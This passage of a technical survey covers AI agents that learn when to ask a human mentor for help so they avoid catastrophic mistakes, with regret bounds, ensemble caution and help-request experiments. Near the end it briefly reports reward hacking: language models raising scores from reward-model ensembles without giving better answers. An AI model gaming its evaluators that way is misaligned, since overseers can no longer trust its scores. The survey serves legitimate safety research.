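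The assumption is stronger than it looks. If the doctor starts ordering biopsies at 5 mm, the two choices must be almost equally safe for a patient with a 5 mm spot, because patients just above and just below the cutoff are very similar. A risk that jumps at some size would break the assumption. Plaut and colleagues respond that inputs on either side of such a jump are not really similar, and that a better numerical description would place them far apart. Much of the difficulty then lies in measuring the distance from a new input to earlier ones, which the agent must be able to do even though it doesn't have to know $L$ or the description itself.

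Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's action meant certain catastrophe, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues show that no agent can do this without asking too often, even with the restrictions on mentors and inputs that make their positive result possible.

### Why similarity is not enough

Even with local generalization, an agent can fail if the mentor's behaviour is complicated enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which an agent queries the mentor falls to zero as $T$ grows, the agent's worst-case expected regret approaches 1, the largest possible value. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would always have avoided. The result holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

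The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into equal sections. A separate coin flip for each section decides which of two actions is safe there, so a query in one section gives the agent no information about the next. The wrong action does the most harm in the middle of a section and none at the edges. Local generalization limits how steeply the harm can rise, so narrower sections are less dangerous.

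With $L = 1$, a million rounds, 1,000 queries and 10,000 sections, at least 9,000 sections never receive a query. The agent has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about half of them. Each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 0.000025, so after 450,000 of them the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections has to lie between the number of queries and the number of rounds. With 1,000 sections, the agent could query each one and learn every safe action. With a million, the sections would be so narrow that even an agent that was wrong every time would have at least an $e^{-1/2}$, or 0.61, chance of avoiding disaster. When the share of rounds with a query approaches zero, there is always a number of sections between these limits that allows for a mentor that defeats the agent. So an agent that knows nothing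 about how its mentor decides must keep asking at a steady rate or accept near-certain disaster.

### Mentors whose behaviour follows a pattern

The mentor in the proof follows 10,000 unrelated rules, whereas a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the spot is larger than some cutoff follows only one. Plaut and colleagues show that an agent can succeed if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a suitable class, such as all rules with a single size cutoff.

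They use two standard measures of how complicated a class is. One, for two actions, is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. Cutoffs have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff results in a biopsy for the patient with the smaller spot while the patient with the larger spot is sent home. The mentors in the impossibility proof have a VC dimension equal to the number of sections, which grows without limit as $T$ grows.

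The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing inputs one at a time. It is infinite for cutoffs on a continuous scale, because the opponent can keep presenting the midpoint of the range where the cutoff might still lie, declaring the learner's prediction wrong, and repeating this with the remaining half.

Smoothed inputs prevent this trick. The opponent chooses only a probability distribution for each input, and no set of inputs may be more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. With $\sigma = 0.01$, a band covering a thousandth of the range can have a probability of at most 10%, so the opponent can't keep placing inputs in ever narrower intervals. Situations can still be arbitrarily rare under smoothing. The guarantee holds if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or if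 it has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are smoothed.

### How the agent decides when to ask

The agent starts by replacing the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it. For the X-ray program, this could be a list of closely spaced cutoffs. It gives each policy the same weight. In each round it then does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it queries the doctor as a random check and reduces the weight of every policy that would have chosen a different action.
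2. If it makes no random check, it picks a policy from the list, with probability proportional to the policy's weight. That policy proposes an action for the current patient.
3. The agent looks for the most similar earlier patient for whom it asked because the case was unfamiliar and the doctor chose the proposed action. If that patient is too different, or there is none, it asks the doctor and records the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

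The search covers only patients for whom the doctor chose the proposed action. Before the program sends someone home, it has to find a similar patient whom the doctor sent home, and a nearly identical patient whom the doctor sent for a biopsy doesn't count.

The weighting method is a version of Hedge, a standard algorithm for learning from a set of competing policies. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. Suppose each input is a single number between 0 and 1 and the job lasts a million rounds. Under Plaut and colleagues' settings, the agent makes a random check in one round out of ten, and the similarity check requires an earlier case within 0.0001 of the current input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes at most about 100 mistakes, each doing at most 0.0001$L$ of harm, for a total of 0.01$L$. Unlike the learner in *Knows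 What It Knows*, which had to ask whenever it might be wrong, this agent can risk a mistake when the harm would be small.

For inputs with $n$ dimensions and a class of VC or Littlestone dimension $d$, the bounds on the expected regret (left) and the expected number of queries (right) are proportional to

$$\frac{L\,d\,\log T}{\sigma\;T^{1/(2n+1)}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T^{\,1-1/(4n+2)}\left(D^n + \frac{d\,\log T}{\sigma}\right),$$

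where $D$ is the greatest distance between any two inputs. The factor $\sigma$ drops out when the Littlestone dimension is finite. The number of dimensions matters enormously, as these figures show. They include only the powers of $T$ and leave out constants and the other factors:

| Input dimensions | Regret shrinks as | Queries grow as | Share of a million rounds with a query | Rounds before the share falls to 10% |
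| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $T^{-1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | 10% | $10^6$ |
| 3 | $T^{-1/7}$ | $T^{13/14}$ | 37% | $10^{14}$ |
| 10 | $T^{-1/21}$ | $T^{41/42}$ | 72% | $10^{42}$ |

The agent needs a recorded case near almost every input it might meet. If "near" means within about a tenth of the range on every dimension, the agent needs roughly 10 cases for inputs with one dimension, 1,000 for three dimensions and 10 billion for ten.

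Plaut and colleagues summarize their result by saying that avoiding catastrophe with a mentor's help is no harder than ordinary online learning. This is right about which policy classes an agent can learn, but the agent may still take impractically long to learn them.

This method has an important advantage over the value-of-information rule in rare situations because the agent doesn't need to estimate how likely a situation is or how much harm a mistake would do, which are the estimates it is least able to make. It asks when the situation arises. The disadvantage is that it can't tell a dangerous novelty from a harmless one. A tidying robot would ask about a cup in an unusual colour as readily as about an unmarked bottle of acid, unless its measure of distance gave little weight to colour. The method also limits the number of queries without considering whether any particular one is worth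 the mentor's time.

### Asking when possible worlds disagree

In earlier methods, the agent kept a probability for each way the world might work and updated it by Bayes' rule, rather than measuring similarity. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies environments with traps, which are states that permanently reduce the reward an agent can earn. In its simplest example, one action earns a reward of 1 every round, and the other leads to a state where the agent never earns anything again. In a second possible world, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't guarantee a good result by itself, but it can find out which action is safe by letting a mentor who avoids traps act once.

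Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the mentor's behavior. At regular intervals, it draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and starts following the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses it has not ruled out. If the mentor would never take that action under one of them, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent delegates the decision to the mentor. Because the agent delegates only when the hypotheses disagree about the mentor, each answer is expected to reduce its uncertainty by some minimum amount, which limits how many times it needs to ask.

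The mentor can be mediocre, as long as they never enter a trap and have at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent also learns from rewards, so it can do much better than its mentor and approach the best possible performance. If about a million rounds matter to the agent before discounting makes later ones negligible, the bound on regret grows like $10^{6 \times 3/4}$, or about 32,000 rounds' worth of reward, and the bound on the number of delegations grows like $10^{6/4}$, or about 32. But both bounds also include a factor of the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. The regret bound is then uninformative until about $10^{12}$ rounds matter.

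Rare dangers are a particular problem for this agent because it discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. If it kept them all, it would have to delegate whenever a trap was even remotely possible. With 100 hypotheses that start out equally likely and a threshold of 0.0001, the agent has up to about a 1% chance of discarding the true one, and it could then walk into a trap that it once knew was possible. Making the threshold ten times smaller makes this error less likely but multiplies the bound on delegations by ten.

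### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst plausible world. The agent collects its models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a set level $\beta$. It then finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any of those models and chooses the policy for which that reward is highest.

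Suppose a delivery robot has three models and can take a shortcut or the main road:

| Model | Probability | Value of the shortcut | Value of the main road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The shortcut is worth 0.66 on average and the main road 0.55. With $\beta = 0.95$, the robot considers only models A and B, whose probabilities total 0.96. In the worst case under these models, the shortcut is worth 0.1 and the main road 0.5, so the robot prefers the main road. With $\beta = 0.97$, it must also consider model C, in which both routes lead to disaster. The worst case for every option is then 0, so the robot asks its mentor.

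The agent also asks when the mentor might do considerably better than it would. It draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random amount. If the mentor's value is 0.8, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5 and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers with probability 0.15. Without this rule, a pessimistic agent would explore very little and miss better ways of doing things. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its probability of asking approaches zero.

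The main safety result is that, for any event that has never happened and is simple enough to describe, an agent with $\beta$ close enough to 1 will probably never be the first to cause it, whether or not the designers thought to forbid it. The proof uses a model that matches the true world exactly until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. Until then, every observation fits this model as well as it fits the true one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps considering this model, and any plan that would cause the event has a worst case of zero.

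This addresses rare situations more directly than a similarity check does, but it can require extreme pessimism. The chance of failure is at most $(1-\beta)/(c_E\,w)$, where $w$ is the initial probability of the true model and $c_E\,w$ is the initial probability of the model in which the event ends all reward. If $c_E\,w$ is 1 in 100,000, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.9999999. The agent would then treat a vast number of harmless events as possible disasters, since almost any action is the first of some kind, and would presumably ask the mentor very often early on. Letting the mentor act for a while before the agent starts would help, because the evidence would raise the probability of the true model.

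Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level, and computing its beliefs is infeasible except for very simple sets of models. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents a related agent that imitates the mentor without using rewards. It deliberately underestimates how likely the mentor is to take each action, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability. If its estimates are 0.7 for turning left and 0.2 for turning right, it asks one time in ten. Events that would be unlikely with the mentor in charge provably remain unlikely with the imitator in charge, and queries quickly become less frequent.

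All of these Bayesian agents need the truth to be among the possibilities they start with. Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't need this for the environment. It finds the nearest recorded case, which is much easier than updating beliefs about every possible world. But it still needs a list of ways the mentor might behave, and similarity has to be a reliable guide to danger.

### When actions change what happens next

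The 2024 result compares the agent and the mentor on the same series of inputs, so it overlooks the harm an agent can do by getting into a bad position. For example, a driver may be handling an icy mountain road correctly but be there only because of an earlier wrong turn.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to environments where each action affects the next state, some changes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. The agent must earn reward as well as stay safe. Regret now compares the total reward the agent and the mentor would each earn if run separately from the same starting point. Suppose one action leads permanently to a state called Heaven and another to one called Hell. An agent that chooses Hell adds to its regret in every later round. Under the older definition, its regret would stop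 growing after the first choice, because the mentor couldn't do any better from Hell.

Their proof splits the regret into two parts. Write $s_t^m$ for the mentor's states and $s_t$ for the agent's, and let $r$ be the reward. The regret is the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[r\big(s_t^m,\pi^m(s_t^m)\big) - r\big(s_t,\pi^m(s_t)\big)\Big] + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[r\big(s_t,\pi^m(s_t)\big) - r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

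The left sum is the loss from being in worse states, which would remain even if the mentor took over there. The right sum is the loss from taking worse actions in the states the agent reached. In the driver example, the wrong turn adds to the left sum and bad driving on the ice adds to the right sum.

The agent never uses its payoffs, so its guarantee against catastrophe holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that reflect the chance of moving into particular states, which shows that the agent is unlikely to stray far from the states the mentor would have reached. Being in the wrong state reduces the reward by at most one unit per round, so the total regret is at most about $T$ times the regret for avoiding catastrophe, measured here as a sum. An algorithm for avoiding catastrophe therefore works unchanged in these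 environments.

The regret and the number of queries both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, again ignoring logarithms and other factors. Over a million rounds, the agent would query in about 3% of rounds with one dimension and 53% with ten. These percentages are lower than the 2024 algorithm's 10% and 72%, mainly because different settings reduce the number of queries in exchange for a slightly higher bound on the risk of catastrophe.

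This is a substantial extension, but smoothing is a more demanding assumption here because it must also hold for the environment's own changes from one state to the next. If states lie on a continuous scale and each one exactly determines the next, the inputs aren't smoothed. The guarantee then needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which even simple cutoff rules don't have. The agent also ignores any rewards it could observe, so unlike Kosoy's agent, it can't discover that its mentor could do better.

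### Who the mentor is and whether anyone answers

All these guarantees depend on how good the mentor is. If the mentor has a 0.9999 chance of acting safely in each of 10,000 rounds, their chance of acting safely in all of them is 0.37, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the system if there is no such person. A mentor's safety is hardest to ensure in rare situations. A doctor who is excellent with common cases may never have seen the unusual one that makes the program ask. The model also assumes that the mentor's policy stays fixed, while real people get tired and change their minds.

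Whether the mentor chooses an action or approves the agent's also matters. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognize a complicated series of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never have carried it out themselves. Vetoing the agent's actions therefore requires a mentor to understand its plans, in addition to having the competence needed to demonstrate an action.

The proofs apply only if the agent's class of policies includes its mentor's policy. A very broad class is more likely to include a real doctor's policy, but learning takes longer. If inputs are one-dimensional, and $L/\sigma$ and the hidden constant are both set to 1, the regret bound stays below 1, and so becomes informative, after about 100 rounds for a class of VC dimension 1 and about 30 trillion rounds for a class of VC dimension 1,000.

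Every query in these models also gets an immediate answer. A car that needs help within half a second can't wait for a reply, and one person can't stand by for millions of agents. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) therefore replaces the mentor with the option to do nothing. Doing nothing always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose an arbitrarily large amount. The agent has a policy that works well in familiar situations, and the reward for using it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from those situations.

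If acting earns 0.5 in the most familiar situation and $L$ is 0.1, acting at a distance of 3 earns at least 0.2, but at a distance of 20 it could lose up to 1.5. The agent can therefore experiment at moderate distances, where mistakes are tolerable, to learn how far it can trust its policy. Liaw and Plaut prove that the average regret per round approaches zero for any fixed distribution of inputs, although the bound again worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

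They also prove that caution can't always replace a mentor. Suppose $L = 1$ and all of an agent's 1,000 inputs are at a distance of 1,000. Acting might earn 1 each time, or it might lose 999 each time. Trying it once could lose 999, while never acting could mean missing a total of 1,000. The agent can't find out safely, because doing nothing doesn't reveal what acting would have done. A mentor could tell it immediately. Caution also requires that doing nothing be safe, which is plausible for a program that can leave an X-ray unread for an hour but not for a car in moving traffic.

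Even with a perfect mentor, the guarantee can require a very long horizon. For ten-dimensional inputs, on the same assumptions and with a VC dimension of 1, the 2024 regret bound doesn't fall below 1 until about $10^{42}$ rounds. These are worst-case bounds, so an agent might do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with records of past decisions so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with queries. A hospital has plenty of records of common cases, so the program's questions would then mostly concern the rare ones.

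The agent would still have to recognize a rare case as unfamiliar. The proofs assume that it measures distance perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* that agents in a simple video game often asked for help only after making their mistake.

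## Agents that must notice a situation is unfamiliar

An agent can ask for help when it needs it only if it recognizes that its knowledge doesn't cover its situation. It can use its own uncertainty as the signal, asking whenever no action looks clearly best. Trinh and colleagues' agent did this but asked too late. It had learned to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, on training levels where the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent would jump over it and keep running right. It rarely asked at the coin and mostly asked at the right-hand wall. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of those requests came early enough to help.

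The agent was confident about what to do when it reached the coin, so its uncertainty could not serve as a warning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives a general explanation. A classifier's uncertainty reflects how hard it is to choose among the labels it knows, but the agent needs to detect whether the input is unfamiliar. For example, a digit classifier will be uncertain about a scrawled digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, even though that kind of input is familiar, yet it may confidently label an unfamiliar picture of a boot as a 5.

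Researchers have tried two main approaches. An agent can compare the predictions of many models and treat disagreement as a sign that it lacks knowledge, or it can use experience to learn when asking is useful.

### Many reward models instead of one

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) gave an agent pictures of handwritten digits and eleven actions. Ten actions each name a digit and earn 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The eleventh always earns 0.25. The researchers think of it as asking for help, but the agent sees only eleven numbered actions and their rewards. The agent never receives an answer, so it can't learn by asking. After training on 60,000 digits, it sees pictures of clothing and letters, for which it gets no feedback.

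A reward model is a neural network that predicts the reward for each action. It produces predictions for a boot just as it does for a digit. An agent that chose the action with the highest predicted reward asked for help with less than 2% of the clothing, because it answered whenever at least one of its ten guesses had a predicted reward above 0.25.

Many different reward functions fit the 60,000 digits about equally well but give different results for a boot. Mohammedalamen and colleagues sampled some of these functions by training 2,000 networks, each with different random starting weights and a different ordering of the training pictures. The networks make similar predictions for digits, but for a boot, one may predict a reward for "five" and another for "eight". Their predictions for the eleventh action still match, because its reward never varied in training and each network learned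 to predict a constant.

The agent then plans with k-of-N optimization:

1. It draws N reward models at random.
2. It calculates how well its current policy would do under each one, and keeps the k models with the lowest results.
3. It shifts its policy towards actions that would do better on average under those k models.
4. It repeats this with a new draw, 100 times in these experiments.

Suppose N is 5 and the picture shows a boot. The five models predict rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0 for "five", and 0 for every other digit. All of them predict 0.25 for asking.

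| k | Average reward for "five" under the worst k models | Reward for asking | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | Ask |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | Ask |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.25 | Ask |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.25 | Answer "five" |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.25 | Answer "five" |

With k = 5, the agent averages all five predictions and answers. For a real 5, the lowest of the five predictions might be 0.97, so the agent would answer even with k = 1.

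Because the agent keeps drawing new models, the setting determines what share of the models must give a low prediction before it asks. Suppose every model predicts either 0.9 or 0 for "five". An agent that plans for the worst 1 of 20 models will ask if more than about 6% of all the models predict 0, while an agent that plans for the average will ask only if more than 72% do.

### Boots, letters and digits

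The most cautious agent, with k = 1 and N = 20, asked for help at these rates:

| How the agent planned | Digits | Clothing | Letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separately for each picture | 2% | 89% | 68% |
| For all the pictures together | Almost never | 29% | 6% |

Most of the letters the agent didn't ask about, such as O, S and Z, look like digits. A household robot could similarly fail to ask about a bottle of acid that looks like a bottle of water.

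The difference between the rows matters for rare situations. An agent that plans for thousands of pictures at once prepares for the reward model that would be worst overall, which may be no more pessimistic than the others about any particular boot. Similarly, an agent that planned for a whole year at once would give little weight to models that predict harm in a situation taking up a thousandth of the year, so it would have to plan again when that situation arises.

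When unfamiliar pictures are rare, an agent that asks about even 2% of familiar ones will ask mostly needless questions. If one picture in 1,000 shows unfamiliar clothing and the rest show familiar digits, the agent will ask about roughly 20 digits for each item of clothing. Someone who gets 20 needless questions for every useful one may stop reading the questions carefully.

In another task, help was available only some of the time, and a signal in the input showed when. The reward for naming a digit correctly rose from 1 for a zero to 10 for a nine, and the loss for a wrong answer rose with the number named, from 2/9 to 11/9. Asking earned 0.05 when help was available and lost 11/9 when it wasn't. When shown clothing instead of digits, the cautious agents asked often if help was available. If it wasn't, they never asked and tended to name low numbers, which had the smallest losses.

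Caution also reduced accuracy on ordinary digits in this task. When the 1-of-20 agent planned for one picture at a time and could ask for help, it asked about 10.4% of the ordinary digits and labelled 84.1% correctly. An agent that planned for the average labelled 99.3% correctly. Without help, the 1-of-20 agent labelled 88.5% correctly.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also repeated the first task with slightly noisy rewards and less training data. With only 600 digits, planning for worse cases didn't make the agent more likely to ask about clothing or letters, because its models hadn't learned that asking, the eleventh action, reliably earns 0.25. With 6,000 digits it did, and the effect was even stronger than with 60,000. So the agent needs enough ordinary experience to learn what is safe, even though it needs no examples of unfamiliar situations. It also has to assume that the safe action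 stays safe in those situations. All 2,000 models would predict 0.25 for asking about a boot even if the person on call knew nothing about boots.

The method can make an agent cautious when there is nobody to ask. In a simple driving simulation, obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training but on the road during testing. The cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while those that planned for the average almost always drove at full speed. This worked because some of the reward models extended the penalty for hitting an obstacle from the ditch to the road. But the agent already knew how the car would respond to each action, and it had to consider every possible state separately, so the method would need considerable changes before it could work in a real car.

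### Learning from reward when to ask

In *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2022) let an agent learn by trial and error which questions help it. The agent must find an object in a simulated house, such as a mug in a kitchen. The researchers first trained a navigation policy on detailed descriptions of each location. They then removed much of the detail, to imitate the poorer perception a robot would have in a real house, and trained a second policy to decide when to ask.

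At each step, this second policy can make the move that the first one recommends, declare that it has arrived, or make one of three requests to a simulated assistant. It can ask for details of its current location, details of the goal, or a subgoal about halfway to the goal. Each move or request adds 0.01 to its loss, and stopping in the wrong place adds the remaining distance. The agent learns to make a request when doing so tends to reduce its total loss, without being shown examples of good questions.

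| Test | Success without help | Similar requests, mostly at random times | Learned requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar house, new starting room | 43.4% | 78.8% | 85.8% |
| Familiar house, new type of object | 16.4% | 68.5% | 78.2% |
| Unfamiliar house | 3.0% | 12.7% | 19.8% |

Asking raised success in unfamiliar houses by 16.8 percentage points. The middle column suggests that 9.7 of those points came from getting information at all and 7.1 from choosing the right moments to ask. The agent averaged 4.8 requests per task, about a quarter of its actions, and 11.1 moves. Its other actions were decisions that it had reached a goal or subgoal.

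The agent asked about the goal once, at the first step, and asked about its location less often as the task went on. It requested most of its subgoals in the middle of a task, after it had tried to reach the goal and failed. Waiting until then is sensible when a wrong turn adds a loss of only 0.01, but it would be a bad habit where the first mistake is irreversible. An agent trained where mistakes carry small penalties has no incentive to ask sooner.

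Success in unfamiliar houses was still below 20%, mainly because the agent couldn't follow the directions it was given. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced its movements with ones that always reached the subgoal, success rose to 92.6%. In a separate set of tests, letting the agent ask for subgoals of subgoals raised success in unfamiliar houses from 21.6% to 33.5%. But when looking for new types of object in familiar houses, the same agent overestimated how much subgoals would help, and asked for 4.5 per task instead of 1.0 with hardly any improvement.

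An agent can tell from disagreement between models that it lacks knowledge, but not which question to ask or whether it could use the answer. Nguyen and colleagues' agent learns all of this together by trial, since only requests that lead to better results reduce its loss. However, it needed practice on about 65,000 tasks with an assistant who was always available. The digit agent, by contrast, had never seen a boot before it asked about one. Disagreement therefore looks like the better approach for a situation that has never come up, provided that the models do disagree.

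### Models that agree and are wrong

If all five models in the earlier example had predicted at least 0.8 for calling the boot a "five", the agent would have answered however small k was. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this problem for groups of language models that score answers, and the argument applies to other groups of models too. Suppose each of J models makes an error $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all of them and $u_j$ is the model's own. If these errors are independent and average zero, then

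$$\text{variance of the average error} = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

Adding models removes their individual errors but not the error they share, $c$, and disagreement between models depends only on the individual errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that $c$ can't be determined from the scores alone. If the true reward for an input were 0.3 lower and every model's error 0.3 higher, the scores would be the same. Finding $c$ requires an outside check or further assumptions.

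Planning for the worst case helps only if the models' predictions differ by enough to outweigh the error they share. Suppose every model overestimates an action's value by 0.3, plus an individual error drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The lowest of 20 predictions will typically be about 0.19 below the average, so the most pessimistic model will still overestimate the action's value by about 0.11.

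Recent tests suggest that errors shared by several networks are often large in unfamiliar situations. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports on five networks that predict what a simulated environment will do next. The correlation between their disagreement and their error was 0.68 under the kind of behaviour used for the task, but 0.03 under random behaviour, where disagreement was almost useless as a warning. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that separately trained networks for analysing graphs made very similar predictions even when the inputs changed and errors grew.

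*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) also provides a theoretical objection to treating disagreement between networks as ignorance, with proofs for two simplified kinds of training. In one, every network converges to the same predictions, so disagreement disappears. In the other, disagreement comes from the random starting weights, and doubling their scale quadruples its variance even with the same data. A designer who adjusted that scale for some other reason could accidentally make an agent ask much more or less often.

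These results don't invalidate the 89% for clothing, but clothing looks very different from digits, so that success is weak evidence that an agent would notice subtler changes. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) provides a harder test with a simulated robot that waters plants and gets feedback in only one half of a room. In one experiment, every plant in that half needed water, while the other half also contained cacti, which the robot should have left alone. A robot with a single reward model watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, although the two looked different in its observations.

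They then trained 500 reward models with both ordinary plants and cacti in the half with feedback, and put new kinds of plant in the other half. The single-model robot watered one new kind 4.0 times per run, about as often as the ordinary plants nearby. Planning for the worst 1 of 10 models reduced this to about 0.8 times, and the robot kept watering the ordinary plants. The improvement is large, but the 4.0 is a rough average, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 8.0. The robot also had an advantage it lacked in the first room, because the cacti had given its models examples of harm to generalize from. If every plant in training had needed water, all 500 models might well have predicted that a cactus did too.

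An agent that searches hard for high scores makes the problem worse, because it will tend to find the cases its models wrongly agree about. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) identified five ways language models could raise their scores from a whole group of reward models without giving better answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined judgement of several evaluators at first became more accurate at school mathematics problems, but with further training its accuracy fell while its scores kept rising. A robot that plans by comparing thousands of possible actions is also searching for its models' mistakes in this way, unlike one that comes across a rare situation by chance.

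### Too little practice at asking

An agent that learns by trial can miss a rare situation because it never came up in training. If a situation arises in one task out of 10,000, about 65,000 practice tasks will include it six or seven times on average. If it arises in one out of 100,000, there is a 52% chance that they won't include it. Even six examples may have little effect on a policy trained to reduce its average loss over all the tasks.

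Nguyen and colleagues' agent coped with houses it had never seen, but it had practised asking in 18 houses that were new to its movement policy, so it had learned what being in an unfamiliar house was like. It had no similar practice at working without its assistant. *Good Time to Ask* (2022) describes a navigation agent whose teacher was available only part of the time during training, so it also learned to manage alone.

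*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens without such practice. The agents mastered training tasks alone, then faced altered tasks with an expert they could hand control to. The researchers compared 23 methods for deciding when to do so across 19 simulated environments, including confidence thresholds, a detector of unusual inputs and random requests. No method was best in more than three environments, and random requests were among the strongest methods. Policies that had learned when to ask in the test environments did substantially better in 10 of the 19. These results suggest that agents can learn when to ask by trial if they have the right practice, but nobody can provide practice in situations they haven't foreseen.

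A request policy's input also limits what it can learn. Trinh and colleagues trained two request policies directly on the altered CoinRun levels. One received the screen image, and asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the playing agent's internal representation of the screen, and asked more often when the coin was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The playing agent had never needed to detect the coin, so its representation apparently didn't include it.

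Nguyen and colleagues' request policy has the same weakness because it gets all its information about the house from the movement policy's internal state and recommended moves. If the movement policy has learned to ignore something, such as a wet floor, the request policy can't learn to ask about it. Danesh and colleagues likewise found that policies usually did better when they could observe the environment directly.

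They also found a way to imitate unfamiliar conditions using only familiar tasks. They trained a weak agent on a few of those tasks, so that the rest were new to it, and used the fully trained agent as its expert. This was a fairly reliable way to choose between request policies in most of the 19 environments, and designers could perhaps use it to train those policies as well. It would not have helped with the misplaced coin, though, because every training level had the coin at the far right. The weak agent would never have seen it anywhere else, and its expert would have run past a misplaced coin too.

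## A feeding robot that weighs help against the user's effort

Nguyen and colleagues added 0.01 to their agent's loss for every request, no matter how many it had already made. But a person who has just answered three questions may find the fourth more tiresome than the first. Researchers at Cornell University measured how much effort such questions take and used the results in LinUCB-QG, a method for a robot arm that picks up food for people who can't feed themselves. When the robot is given a food it hasn't handled before, it can experiment or ask the person it is feeding how to pick the food up.

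### One choice per attempt

The researchers treat each attempt to pick up food as one round of a contextual bandit, a model of repeated choices. In each round, the agent sees a description of the situation, called the context, picks one action and immediately learns how well it worked, but not how the other actions would have done. A bandit is much simpler than an assistance game because the agent doesn't plan for how its action will affect later rounds.

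A neural network computes the context from a photograph of the food. The robot has six motions, which combine three fork angles with two ways of turning the fork. Any of them works for cantaloupe, but a carrot needs a firm push with the tines across its length, and a soft banana needs a tilted fork. An attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The robot can also ask the person for the best motion, which it then repeats until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

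For each motion $a$ and context $x$, the robot calculates an optimistic estimate of success,

$$\text{UCB}_a(x) = \hat\theta_a \cdot x + b_a(x).$$

The weights $\hat\theta_a$ summarize how the motion has worked so far. The bonus $b_a(x)$ is large when the robot has rarely tried the motion on similar food. LinUCB, a standard bandit algorithm, always picks the motion with the highest total, so it keeps trying motions it knows little about. LinUCB-QG also uses these estimates to calculate a performance gap $G$, which is large when the robot could easily be picking the wrong motion. It then predicts the person's workload on a scale from 0 to 1,

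$$WL_t = \gamma\,WL_0 + \sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \beta_j \cdot q_{t-j} + k,$$

where $WL_0$ is their workload at the start and $q_{t-j}$ describes the question the robot asked $j$ steps ago, if any. Each step lasts ten seconds, and $\gamma$, $\beta_j$ and $k$ are numbers fitted to data. The robot asks when $G > w\,WL_t$, a version of the rule that compares an answer's value with its cost. A higher $w$ gives more weight to the person's effort.

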